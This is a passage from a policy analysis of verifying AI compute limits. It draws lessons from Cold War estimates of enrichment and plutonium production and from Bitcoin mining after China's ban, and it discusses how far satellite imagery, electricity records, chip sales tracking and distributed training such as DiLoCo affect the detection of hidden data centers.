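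The Soviet Union started a pilot centrifuge plant in 1957 and had a full industrial one running by 1964. Bukharin places both at Novouralsk, the closed city that the CIA called Verkh Neyvinsk. So Reeves was estimating the power supply of the site where centrifuges were replacing the diffusion technology his method relied on. Centrifuges with modern efficiency would have needed about 21 MW to match the diffusion plant's whole output. Early machines were probably much less efficient, but even five times as much power would have fit within the 150 MW margin of error.

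US intelligence missed the change. An official estimate in 1964 judged that significant production by centrifuge was unlikely, partly because the Soviet diffusion complex was so large. Good electricity data may have contributed to the mistake, since the power supply was consistent with a large diffusion program and gave analysts no reason to look for anything else. When an Austrian engineer who had worked on the Soviet project returned and patented a centrifuge in the West, the Soviet authorities chose not to dispute the patent because doing so would have revealed their interest.

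Thermal satellite images have the same weakness. *Monitoring large enrichment plants using thermal imagery from commercial satellites* (Bernstein, 2001) examined Landsat-5 images of Portsmouth with pixels 120 m across. In clear weather, the roofs were warm enough for most of the year to show that the plant was running. Comparing neighboring roofs might also have shown that one building had shut down, but the data were too uncertain to prove it. Bernstein concluded that the images could help decide when to inspect a site but weren't reliable enough to use alone, even for plants this large.

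Portsmouth's buildings gave off about 6 kW of heat per square meter of floor. Zhang calculated that detecting a centrifuge plant by its roof temperature would take 20 m pixels and a sensitivity of 0.1°C, which no commercial satellite had in 2000. According to the World Nuclear Association, every enrichment plant operating today uses centrifuges. At 50 kWh per SWU, their combined 2022 capacity of 61.5 million SWU a year needs only about 350 MW. Portsmouth alone used more than six times that much power to produce about an eighth as many SWU.

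### Plutonium reactors

In a reactor, the heat and the plutonium come from the same process. Each time a uranium-235 atom splits, it releases a nearly fixed amount of heat and an average of about 2.4 neutrons. One neutron has to split another atom to keep the reaction going. Some of the others escape or end up in the reactor's structure, and the rest turn uranium-238 into plutonium. Producing one megawatt of heat for a day takes about 1.05 grams of uranium-235, and a reactor that runs on natural uranium and makes weapons-grade plutonium typically yields about 0.9 grams of it. The mass of plutonium is therefore

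$$M = c \times P_{\text{heat}} \times d,$$

where $P_{\text{heat}}$ is the reactor's thermal power in megawatts, $d$ is the number of days it runs, and $c$ is about 0.9 grams per megawatt-day. A 50 MW reactor that runs 80% of the time makes about 13 kg a year.

Zhang's figures for two Soviet reactors at Tomsk in Siberia allow a rough check. One averaged about 1,200 MW from 1958 to 1990 and made about 10 tonnes of plutonium. The other averaged 1,900 MW from 1961 to 1992 and made 14 tonnes. Counting every day in those periods, the reactors made 0.71 and 0.65 grams per megawatt-day. If the averages cover only the time when the reactors were running, shutdowns of a fifth to a quarter of the time would explain the difference from 0.9. No new reactor design could change $c$ as much as the centrifuge changed the electricity needed for enrichment, because the number of neutrons released per split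 atom limits $c$ to not far above 1.

The hard part of estimating a reactor's plutonium production is finding its power. Reactors used to produce plutonium discard most or all of their heat, so analysts have looked at cooling equipment. Lowenhaupt's *Somewhere in Siberia* describes how the CIA did this for the first Tomsk reactor that also generated electricity. At a conference in Geneva in 1958, Soviet delegates showed a film of the plant and said that it produced 100 MW of electricity with an efficiency of 22%, which implies about 455 MW of heat. The film showed four cooling towers, one apparently a spare. Similar towers at an ordinary power station in Tomsk each removed 200–220 MW of heat. Three towers would remove about 600 MW, and adding the 100 MW of electricity gives a reactor power of about 700 MW. Reeves also matched the turbines in the film to a low-pressure model in a Soviet journal,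 which lowered the estimated efficiency to 14%.

But U-2 photographs then showed a channel through which the plant could discharge hot water directly instead of sending it back to the reactor. In that mode, the reactor could run at 1,700 MW with the same electrical output and the same 600 MW going through the towers. Analysts could estimate the extra 1,000 MW from the temperature and flow of the water in the channel, but not from the number of towers.

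| Evidence | Reactor's thermal power |
|---|---|
| Soviet statement (100 MW of electricity at 22% efficiency) | 455 MW |
| Cooling towers and turbines, with water recirculating | 700 MW |
| The same equipment, with hot water discharged | 1,700 MW |
| Lifetime average, from Zhang | 1,200 MW |

Lowenhaupt wrote that the team had deduced the reactor's characteristics "with very great precision". That may be fair for its dimensions, but the two estimates of its power differ by a factor of 2.4. The later average lies halfway between them, so only the higher estimate was safe for setting an upper limit on plutonium production.

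Images are better at showing whether a reactor is running. Zhang and von Hippel (2000), in *Using commercial imaging satellites to detect the operation of plutonium-production reactors*, used declassified spy satellite photographs to show that images with 1 m resolution would reveal the vapor above large cooling towers. Soviet planners had worried about visible steam since 1945, when the physicist Igor Kurchatov argued for moving the first plutonium complex to a lakeside, where lake water could cool the reactors without towers. Thermal satellites can now detect warm lakes too. A cooling pond for 1,000 MW covers two to eight square kilometers, large enough to show up even in Landsat-5 images. After the Chernobyl accident in 1986, those images showed that warm water had stopped flowing into the plant's pond, which meant that all four reactors were off.

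Smaller reactors are harder to assess this way. Pakistan's first plutonium reactor, at Khushab, has a power of about 50 MW. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Analysis of IKONOS Imagery of the Plutonium Production Reactor at Khushab* found that its cooling towers could remove 50 to 100 MW of heat, but a thermal image from Landsat-7 couldn't show whether the reactor was running.

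In 2006, the same institute made a much larger estimate for the second Khushab reactor. It identified a dark ring about 5 m wide in a satellite image of the construction site as the reactor vessel, and concluded that the reactor would exceed 1,000 MW. Cochran (2006), in *What is the Size of Khushab II?*, argued that the ring was more likely a radiation shield with a smaller vessel inside, and that the power would be 40 to 100 MW. The US State Department also thought the institute's figure was more than ten times too high. Experts looking at the same image therefore disagreed by at least a factor of ten about how much plutonium the reactor could make.

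Cochran expected the cooling system to settle the question of the reactor's power. The fan-driven towers at the first Khushab reactor covered about 580 square meters, and an old Soviet handbook gave a capacity of 0.093 to 0.116 MW per square meter, so they could remove 54 to 67 MW of heat. By the same figures, a 1,000 MW reactor would need at least 8,600 square meters of towers, too large an area to overlook. Patton (2012), in *Combining Satellite Imagery and 3D Drawing Tools for Nonproliferation Analysis*, later also used tower area to set an upper bound on each Khushab reactor's plutonium production.

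But extra cooling towers don't prove that a reactor is more powerful. Defense News' *Fourth Pakistani Reactor Meets Long Term Goal* (2015) quotes an expert who regarded it as speculation to infer from their extra towers that the later reactors were more powerful. The same objection applies to data centers, which may have spare chillers. The presence of towers also doesn't show when they are in use. In *Steam Emitted From Second Khushab Reactor Cooling Towers*, Brannan (2010) inferred that the second reactor had started because steam seemed to blur some of the fan blades in an image, but couldn't tell how much power the reactor was producing.

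### Bitcoin mining after China's ban

Bitcoin miners compete to add the next block of transactions to a shared ledger by running specialized computers that make enormous numbers of guesses, called hashes, at the solution to a puzzle. Anyone can estimate the network's total computing speed from the difficulty of the puzzles and how often someone solves one, but outsiders don't know where the machines are or how much electricity they use.

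The University of Cambridge's Centre for Alternative Finance estimated each country's share of mining from the internet addresses of machines connected to several large mining pools, which are groups of miners who combine their work. China's share was about 44% in May 2021, when the government began a crackdown. The center's data showed zero in July and August, but in September the share rose to 22%, or about 30 quintillion hashes per second, making China the second-largest mining country again, after the United States. Its share was still 21% in January 2022.

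Mining on this scale is unlikely to have stopped completely for two months and then returned within one. The network's total speed did fall by roughly half in early summer, so many Chinese machines had been switched off. But the center thought a considerable number of miners had kept working through foreign proxy servers, which made them appear to be in other countries, and may have become less cautious over time. In explaining how mining survived, the center also mentioned off-grid electricity and small, scattered operations.

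The center doubted its own map for the same reason. It thought redirected addresses had inflated the shares of Germany and Ireland, since it knew of little evidence for large mines in either country. The participating pools also handled only part of the world's mining, and their customers may not have been typical. China's 22% is therefore good evidence that mining continued there, but not an accurate measure of how much.

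The load can be calculated from the hardware. Bitmain's Antminer S19 Pro, one of the most efficient machines of the time, used about 30 joules per trillion hashes, and the Antminer S9 from 2016 used about 98. At those rates, China's reported computing speed in September 2021 required between 0.9 and 3 GW. The lower figure is close to the IT power of Colossus 2. China's average electricity consumption that year was about 950 GW, so the miners used at most 0.3% of it, far too little to detect by subtracting known uses from the national total. Mines on the grid showed up on local meters but could look like any other steady industrial load. Off-grid mines appeared only in the records of whoever generated their power.

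### How AI chips compare

Lowenhaupt wrote that a plant's output of fissionable material was directly proportional to its power consumption, and Wasil and colleagues assumed a similarly direct relationship between a data center's energy and its computation. However, the ratio varies much more for computation. Energy per unit of output varied by about 30% for diffusion plants, and physics nearly fixes it for plutonium, but Kimpson and colleagues measured a 25-fold range in energy per unit of computation on a single A100. Power gives a more reliable estimate of the number of running chips, since the H100 figures used earlier range from about 560 W per chip, with a severe power cap and minimal overheads, to 1,452 W. That conversion is still less certain than either nuclear one, even before accounting for different kinds of chips.

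| Product | How well analysts know the energy per unit | How fast it changes | How far production can be divided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uranium from diffusion | Within about 30%, if the plant is of a familiar type | Slowly, until centrifuges cut it about 50-fold | Very little |
| Uranium from centrifuges | Fairly well for commercial plants, but the power is too small to be useful | Gradually | Into small plants |
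| Plutonium | Well | Hardly at all | Into small reactors, each with its own cooling |
| Bitcoin | Well for each machine, poorly for the mix in use | About threefold from 2016 to 2020 | Almost without limit |
| AI computation | Poorly from energy alone, better for a count of known chips | About 26–40% a year | Depends on the work |

At the efficiency trends given earlier for AI chips, a 50-fold improvement like the one from diffusion to centrifuges would take 12 to 17 years. Improvements in AI chips are also easier to track, because Nvidia publishes the speed and power of its chips in order to sell them, whereas the Soviet Union hid its centrifuges for decades. The risk of underestimating compute is greater when a company or government designs a chip for its own use, because the verifier might still assume the efficiency of an older one. Evidence from chip factories would then help more than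 another power meter, just as knowing about the Soviet centrifuges would have helped more than a better estimate of the electricity supply.

Diffusion plants were hard to divide because the gas had to pass through thousands of stages in sequence, and a plant making weapons-grade uranium needed two or three months to reach steady operation. A country could build several small reactors instead of one large one, but each would need fuel, shielding and cooling, and all the spent fuel would have to go to a reprocessing plant. Bitcoin machines hardly need to communicate with each other, so a miner loses little by putting ten in each of a hundred buildings. AI chips that serve a small model to users can work almost as independently, but chips training a large model together have to exchange far more data.

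## Chips spread across many sites

The power and heat at a data center limit only the chips at that data center. To get a limit for a company or a country, a verifier has to add up the limits for all its sites, and the total holds only if the list of sites is complete:

$$N_{\text{total}} \le \sum_i N_i + N_{\text{unknown}},$$

where $N_i$ is the most chips that known site $i$ can run and $N_{\text{unknown}}$ is the number at sites the verifier doesn't know about. Better meters reduce the first term but do nothing to the second. An unknown site with 100 MW of facility power could run about 40,000 B200s at typical overheads, however carefully the verifier had measured everywhere else.

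This is why Baker and colleagues treat known sites separately from hidden data centers and from large collections of chips scattered over many places. Scattered chips draw about as much electricity and release about as much heat as the same chips in one building. But each site has only a small part of the load, and small loads are much more common than large ones.

### How detection depends on the size of a site

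Koopmanschap and Barten examined how well different methods would find sites of 10,000, 1,000 and 100 H100-equivalents. They assumed about 1 kW per H100-equivalent, which is low for actual H100s (about 1.7 kW each with cooling) but about right for B200s in GB200 racks.

| Computing speed | Power | Cooling equipment | Comparable sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 H100-equivalents | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large chiller plants, unusual for a building of that size | 335–1,325 data centers worldwide, plus cryptocurrency mines and heavy industry |
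| 1,000 H100-equivalents | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers like those of a hospital or hotel | Between 1,325 and 30,000 data centers, plus hospitals, hotels and cold-storage warehouses |
| 100 H100-equivalents | 100 kW | Ordinary air-conditioning units | 10,000–30,000 data centers, plus millions of US businesses |

Koopmanschap and Barten argue that a site of 10,000 H100-equivalents stands out because it has unusually large amounts of cooling for its size, since its computers fit in about 2,000 square meters. Of US commercial buildings larger than about 18,500 square meters, 43% have a cooling tower, compared with only 3% of smaller ones. But the United States has nearly 6 million commercial buildings, so 3% is still well over 100,000. The argument therefore depends on the type of tower. A 10 MW site would have a tall array on the ground, while an ordinary commercial building has a small unit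 on the roof. The argument also works less well for data centers without cooling towers, such as OpenAI's in Abilene, where an analyst has to notice the number of chillers instead.

At 1,000 H100-equivalents, a site's cooling equipment is no longer unusual. About 3% of US commercial buildings, with 19% of the floor space, have central chillers. A site of 100 H100-equivalents fits in a 12-meter container, and 43% of commercial buildings have air-conditioning units similar to the ones it would need. Aircraft and drones with access to the airspace can photograph the equipment in more detail, but the detail won't distinguish a site whose equipment is ordinary.

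Electricity records have the same problem. AI data centers tend to draw a high, steady load day and night, but so do many other customers, including smelters, chip factories, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines. The US Energy Information Administration has identified 137 cryptocurrency mines in the United States with a combined capacity of 10,275 MW, an average of 75 MW each. The range of 335 to 1,325 data centers above 10 MW comes from a 2023 estimate by Pilz and Heim, who gave it 70% confidence and thought it was probably too low.

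The number of candidates matters because inspectors have to check them. At ten sites a day, they could check 1,325 data centers in less than five months, but 30,000 would take more than eight years.

The 10 MW boundary comes largely from Joshua Clymer's test of an image classifier. The classifier recognized every data center above 10 MW in the sample and missed all four below it (0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW). Four sites are very little evidence, because a classifier that could find half of all small data centers would still miss four in a row about 6% of the time. The sample also had nothing between 3.2 and 10 MW, so the real boundary could be anywhere in that range. A search of a whole country would also need a very low rate of false alarms. If the classifier wrongly flagged one ordinary building in 1,000, it would produce 1,000 false leads for every million buildings.

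These results assume that nobody is trying to hide the site. If someone is, Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that a verifier couldn't rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although they think the largest would be difficult to conceal. A site with 100,000 H100-equivalents of B200s is the 100 MW site from the earlier examples.

The paper presents the 10,000 figure as uncertain because it rests on a single analysis of public images. More effort might find smaller sites, and intelligence agencies may have better methods than the published ones. The paper also states that it didn't investigate active concealment in enough depth. It leaves out legal and commercial obstacles, consumer GPUs, and how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement.

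Another problem is that images and meters indicate how much power a site uses, while most proposed rules are written in units of computing. If sites below 10 MW were still likely to be missed in 2031, the largest of them would have three to five times the computing speed of a site with the same power today, based on the efficiency trends given earlier.

### How much of the world's AI compute is at known sites

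Koopmanschap and Barten's estimate that Epoch AI's data center database covers 15% of the world's AI compute dates from November 2025. By December 3, 2026, Epoch AI estimated the coverage at 46%, with a 90% confidence interval from 30% to 79%. The world's total AI compute also grew over that year, so the compute at sites in the database more than tripled.

The database lists 15.1 GW of IT power. If unlisted sites need as much power as listed ones for the same computing speed, they have about 18 GW, with a confidence interval of 4 to 35 GW. The width of that interval is about 300 times the power of a hidden 100 MW site.

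Most of the missing compute is probably not hidden. Epoch AI prioritizes the largest sites, concentrates on the United States, and mostly leaves out data centers that opened before 2024. It warns that many sites below 100 MW could add up to a significant amount of compute. Local utilities and building departments know about many of these sites, so a government with access to their records should be able to raise coverage well above 46%.

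Epoch AI's searches also usually start with a clue. For example, its analysts read that Amazon had data centers in Madison County, Mississippi. They found a large area of cleared land in satellite images of the county and compared the buildings there with an Amazon site they already knew in Indiana. They came across other Amazon and Microsoft sites while looking for a Meta site in Ohio. An operator that wanted to keep a site secret would not announce the county, so the database's growth is little evidence of how well the same methods would find a secret site.

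### Regional and national electricity statistics

A hidden site that buys its power from the grid still adds to the electricity statistics. A site drawing a constant 100 MW uses 876,000 MWh a year. The table compares that amount with some totals from earlier sections.

| Area | Load | 100 MW as a share |
|---|---|---|
| Seattle, yearly average | 1 GW | 10% |
| Dominion Energy's data centers, 2024 | 3.6 GW | 2.8% |
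| Texas, record peak as of May 2025 | 85.5 GW | 0.12% |
| China, average in 2021 | 950 GW | 0.01% |

Suppose a verifier can predict a region's electricity use from its known customers with an error of $\varepsilon$. An extra load exceeds the error only if

$$P_{\text{hidden}} > \varepsilon \times P_{\text{region}}.$$

If estimates of regional electricity use have an error of 1%, a 100 MW site would exceed that error only in a region that uses less than 10 GW. In Texas at peak demand, a 1% error is 855 MW.

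An error of 1% would be good. Power lines and transformers lose around 5% of the electricity that US power plants generate, and the exact share varies with the load and the weather. An uncertainty of half a percentage point in that share would be more than 400 MW at peak demand in Texas. Demand also changes with the weather, by many gigawatts between a mild day and a hot one.

Growth in demand can hide a new load just as easily. The metered demand of Dominion's data centers rose by an average of 256 MW a year between 2013 and 2022, so another 100 MW would look like about five months of normal growth. If China's electricity consumption grows by 5% a year, it adds 100 MW in less than a day. The Bitcoin miners who stayed in China after the ban used up to 3 GW, which was still too little to find in the national total.

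There may be no discrepancy in the electricity statistics. If the site pays its bills, the utility counts its electricity as sales to a commercial or industrial customer, so the totals balance but don't show what the electricity was used for.

The records of individual customers are much more useful. A single 100 MW meter stands out almost anywhere, and a list of all customers above 10 MW might be short enough to check one by one. But if the 100 MW were split among 100 sites, each would appear in its utility's records as a 1 MW customer, among the tens of thousands of similar loads in the earlier table. Customer records also leave out power that a site generates for itself.

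Scher and colleagues say that electricity data are generally less sensitive than other intelligence, so states could share them more readily. This is plausible for regional totals, but customer records would reveal a lot about a country's industry, including its weapons factories, so a government might be reluctant to hand them over.

### Counting chips from the factory

Sales records can set a limit that doesn't depend on finding every building. If a verifier knows how many chips the world has made, the number still to be found is

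$$N_{\text{unlocated}} = N_{\text{made}} - N_{\text{scrapped}} - N_{\text{counted}},$$

where $N_{\text{counted}}$ is the number that inspectors have confirmed at known sites. Dividing a cluster among a hundred buildings makes each one harder to find but doesn't change this balance.

Only a few companies would have to disclose their records. Koopmanschap and Barten note that Taiwan's TSMC makes nearly all advanced logic chips and dominates the packaging that joins them to memory. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the type of memory that leading accelerators use. Scher and colleagues propose collecting several years of sales records from chipmakers, including Nvidia, AMD and Huawei, and from server manufacturers such as Dell and Supermicro, and comparing them with the clusters that operators declare. They expect that even secret government programs bought most of their chips through traceable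 channels. The comparison offers less assurance if a government controls both the chipmaker and its records.

Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of the 20.2 million chips in Koopmanschap and Barten's data to their owners. Of the other 4.5 million, 1.12 million were in China and 3.36 million belonged to smaller companies or unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think that further work could trace most of these, which would leave roughly a million chips unaccounted for. They treat that number as a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster.

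Manufacturers have sold many more chips since that count. Epoch AI's figures for December 2026 imply that the world's AI data centers have about 43 GW of facility power, with a range of 25 to 65 GW. Its estimate for all the chips sold through 2025 was 30 GW. If the share of chips without a known owner has stayed the same, the number of those chips has grown with sales.

The computing power of a million chips depends on their model. A million A100s add up to about 315,000 H100-equivalents and a million B200s to 2.5 million, compared with 1.11 million at Colossus 2. The sales records therefore have to include the model of each chip.

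The records would also have to be extremely complete to rule out a single hidden site. A cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents needs about 40,000 B200s, or 0.2% of the 20.2 million chips. A cluster of 10,000 H100-equivalents needs only 0.02%. Scrapped chips alone could leave a larger gap in the records. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) cites figures showing that Meta had 419 hardware failures in 54 days while training a model on 16,384 H100s. That is about one failure a year for every six chips. If one failure in ten ended with a discarded chip, the owners of 20 million chips would discard about 350,000 a year, and a verifier would need evidence that the owners had destroyed them.

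The chip count limits the total number of hidden chips, and images limit how many could be at one site, so using both gives a stronger result than using either alone. The chip count would allow a hidden cluster of a million H100s, but that cluster would need about 1.7 GW of facility power, making its site one of the largest in the world. If the missing chips exist and are running, they are more likely to be spread across many smaller sites.

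New chips are easier to control than old ones. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that if an agreement tracked every new chip from the factory to a monitored site, it would require only one search for hidden chips, when the agreement began. Old chips also become less important as they wear out and newer ones outperform them, though this would take longer under an agreement that slowed chip development.

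### Training one model at several sites

The importance of scattered chips depends partly on whether they can work together. In ordinary large-scale training, groups of chips hold copies of the model and process different data. After every step, all the groups must average their gradients, the lists of adjustments to the model's parameters, before any can continue. A step often takes only seconds. Sending all the parameters of a 12-billion-parameter model, at two bytes each, takes 38 to 96 seconds over a connection of 2 to 5 gigabits per second (Gbps), so chips in distant buildings would spend most of their time waiting.

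One solution is a faster connection between sites. Nvidia trained its 340-billion-parameter Nemotron-4 model on about 3,000 GPUs in two data centers roughly 1,000 km apart. Training ran at more than 96% of the speed of a single site with the same number of GPUs. StorageReview's *WhiteFiber’s Project Redwood links two H200 clusters into one 111.2 Tbps supercluster* describes a commercial 111,200 Gbps link between clusters 52 miles apart. Google has trained models across multiple sites for years. According to Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*, Google used several data centers to train its first Gemini model, but didn't disclose how many or how far apart.

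The other solution is to communicate less. DiLoCo, a method that Google DeepMind introduced in 2023, lets each site train its own copy of the model for $H$ steps before it exchanges anything. The sites then average how far their copies have moved,

$$\Delta = \frac{1}{M} \sum_{m=1}^{M} \left(\theta_m^{\text{start}} - \theta_m^{\text{end}}\right),$$

where $M$ is the number of sites and $\theta_m$ stands for the parameters at site $m$. They use $\Delta$ to update a shared model and start again from there. This divides the amount of communication by $H$. A later version sends the model in pieces while training continues, which also lowers the peak.

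Douillard (2026) reports in *Decoupled DiLoCo* that Google trained a 12-billion-parameter model across four US regions over connections of 2 to 5 Gbps, and that training was more than 20 times faster than with conventional synchronization. In a simulation with eight data centers, the new method needed 0.84 Gbps, compared with 198 Gbps for ordinary training. Models trained with the new method averaged 64.1% on a set of benchmarks, against 64.4% for ordinary training.

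The sites don't need identical chips, and they don't have to wait for each other. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes a training run that mixed two generations of Google's TPUs without loss of quality, even though the slowest lagged the fastest by 18%. In a simulation with 1.2 million chips that each failed once a year on average, the method kept 88% of the chips' time productive, compared with 58% for conventional training that can adapt to failures. Developers therefore have good commercial reasons to train this way, so a verifier shouldn't treat it as a sign of cheating.

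| Demonstration | Model size | Sites and connection | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia, Nemotron-4 | 340 billion parameters | Two sites, 1,000 km apart | Over 96% of single-site speed |
| Google, Decoupled DiLoCo | 12 billion | Four US regions, 2–5 Gbps | Over 20 times faster than conventional synchronization |
| DiLoCoX | Over 100 billion | Low-bandwidth clusters | Much faster than conventional training on such clusters |
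| Covenant-72B | 72.7 billion | Internet | Chips computing 94.5% of the time |

Rahman calls Covenant-72B the largest published run based on DiLoCo. *DiLoCoX* (2025) reports a model with more parameters, so Rahman is presumably ranking the runs by total computation. Training Covenant-72B took about 4.8 × 10²³ operations. Epoch AI's estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5 (2025) is nearly 140 times as high.

Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale* finds that the computation used in internet-based training runs has been growing about 20-fold a year. At that pace, these runs would reach GPT-5's level in less than two years. Epoch AI considers frontier training over the internet technically feasible, but doubts that decentralized developers will gather enough chips to keep up with the leading companies this decade. A large company or a state would have less trouble getting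 them. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* outlines a 10 GW training run across a dozen sites, but Epoch AI expects developers to build multi-gigawatt data centers first.

### Efficiency lost with many small sites

The demonstrations at a few large sites lost very little efficiency. With many small ones, the losses are probably much greater. Rahman models the efficiency of distributed training as a product,

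$$\eta = \eta_H \times \eta_{\text{comp}} \times \eta_{\text{rep}},$$

in which the factors represent the losses from synchronizing less often, from compressing the data, and from averaging many copies of the model. The first costs 2–10% and the second about 1%. The third is by far the largest, because copies that learn from different data drift apart, and their average may be worse than any of them. In Rahman's results, the overall efficiency is about 80% with two sites and 26% with a hundred. Over connections of 100 megabits per second, typical of a household, training costs about three times as much as in a single cluster.

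These numbers are uncertain because Rahman fitted the model to experiments with at most 16 copies and 16 billion parameters, then extrapolated to hundreds of copies. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) presents DiLoCo more favorably, citing research in which it did better as models grew and sometimes outperformed ordinary training. Rahman's model accounts for the benefit of larger models, so the main uncertainty is how well DiLoCo works across a very large number of sites. Covenant-72B did better than several of Rahman's original assumptions.

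The lost efficiency increases the total load. If a single cluster needs 10 MW to finish a training run in a given time, a hundred sites running at 26% efficiency need about 38 MW in total and almost four times as many chips. Each site is harder to notice, but the extra chips appear in sales records. Rahman therefore considers chip tracking one of the most effective countermeasures, along with whistleblower programs, and expects little from monitoring internet traffic.

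Rahman also finds that a registration threshold of 16 H100-equivalents, as in Scher and colleagues' draft treaty, wouldn't reliably prevent large training runs spread across smaller sites. Rahman proposes limiting the memory of unregistered hardware as well as its speed, since memory determines how large a model each site can train.

### Which work scattered chips can do

For serving models to users, scattered chips are nearly as useful as a single cluster, because each request is independent and text takes up very little bandwidth. A site that generates 10,000 tokens a second, at about four bytes each, sends 0.3 megabits per second. Each site needs enough memory to hold the whole model. A model with a trillion parameters takes up one terabyte at one byte per parameter, and a rack of 72 Blackwell GPUs has 13.8 terabytes. That rack computes about as fast as 180 H100s, which is near the smallest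 size that Koopmanschap and Barten considered.

| Work | Data exchanged between sites | Value of scattered chips compared with one cluster |
|---|---|---|
| Serving a model that fits at each site | Requests and answers | Nearly equal |
| Generating training data, testing models, running many small experiments | Inputs and results | Nearly equal |
| Reinforcement learning | Attempts at tasks and updated parameters | Often close, depending on how frequently the model changes |
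| Pretraining at a few large sites | Parameters or gradients, over fast links | Nearly equal in the demonstrations so far |
| Pretraining at many small sites | Compressed parameter changes | Perhaps a quarter to a third, by Rahman's estimates |

Rahman considers fine-tuning and reinforcement learning easier to distribute than pretraining. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a task and learns from the successful ones. Generating these attempts is the same kind of work as serving users and can take up much of the computation.

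For a rule about serving models, a verifier should count the chips at all sites in full. For pretraining, a hundred sites with 1,000 H100-equivalents each might do only as much as a single cluster of 26,000. A strict upper limit should still count all 100,000, because methods for training across sites are improving quickly and the chips could do other work in the meantime.
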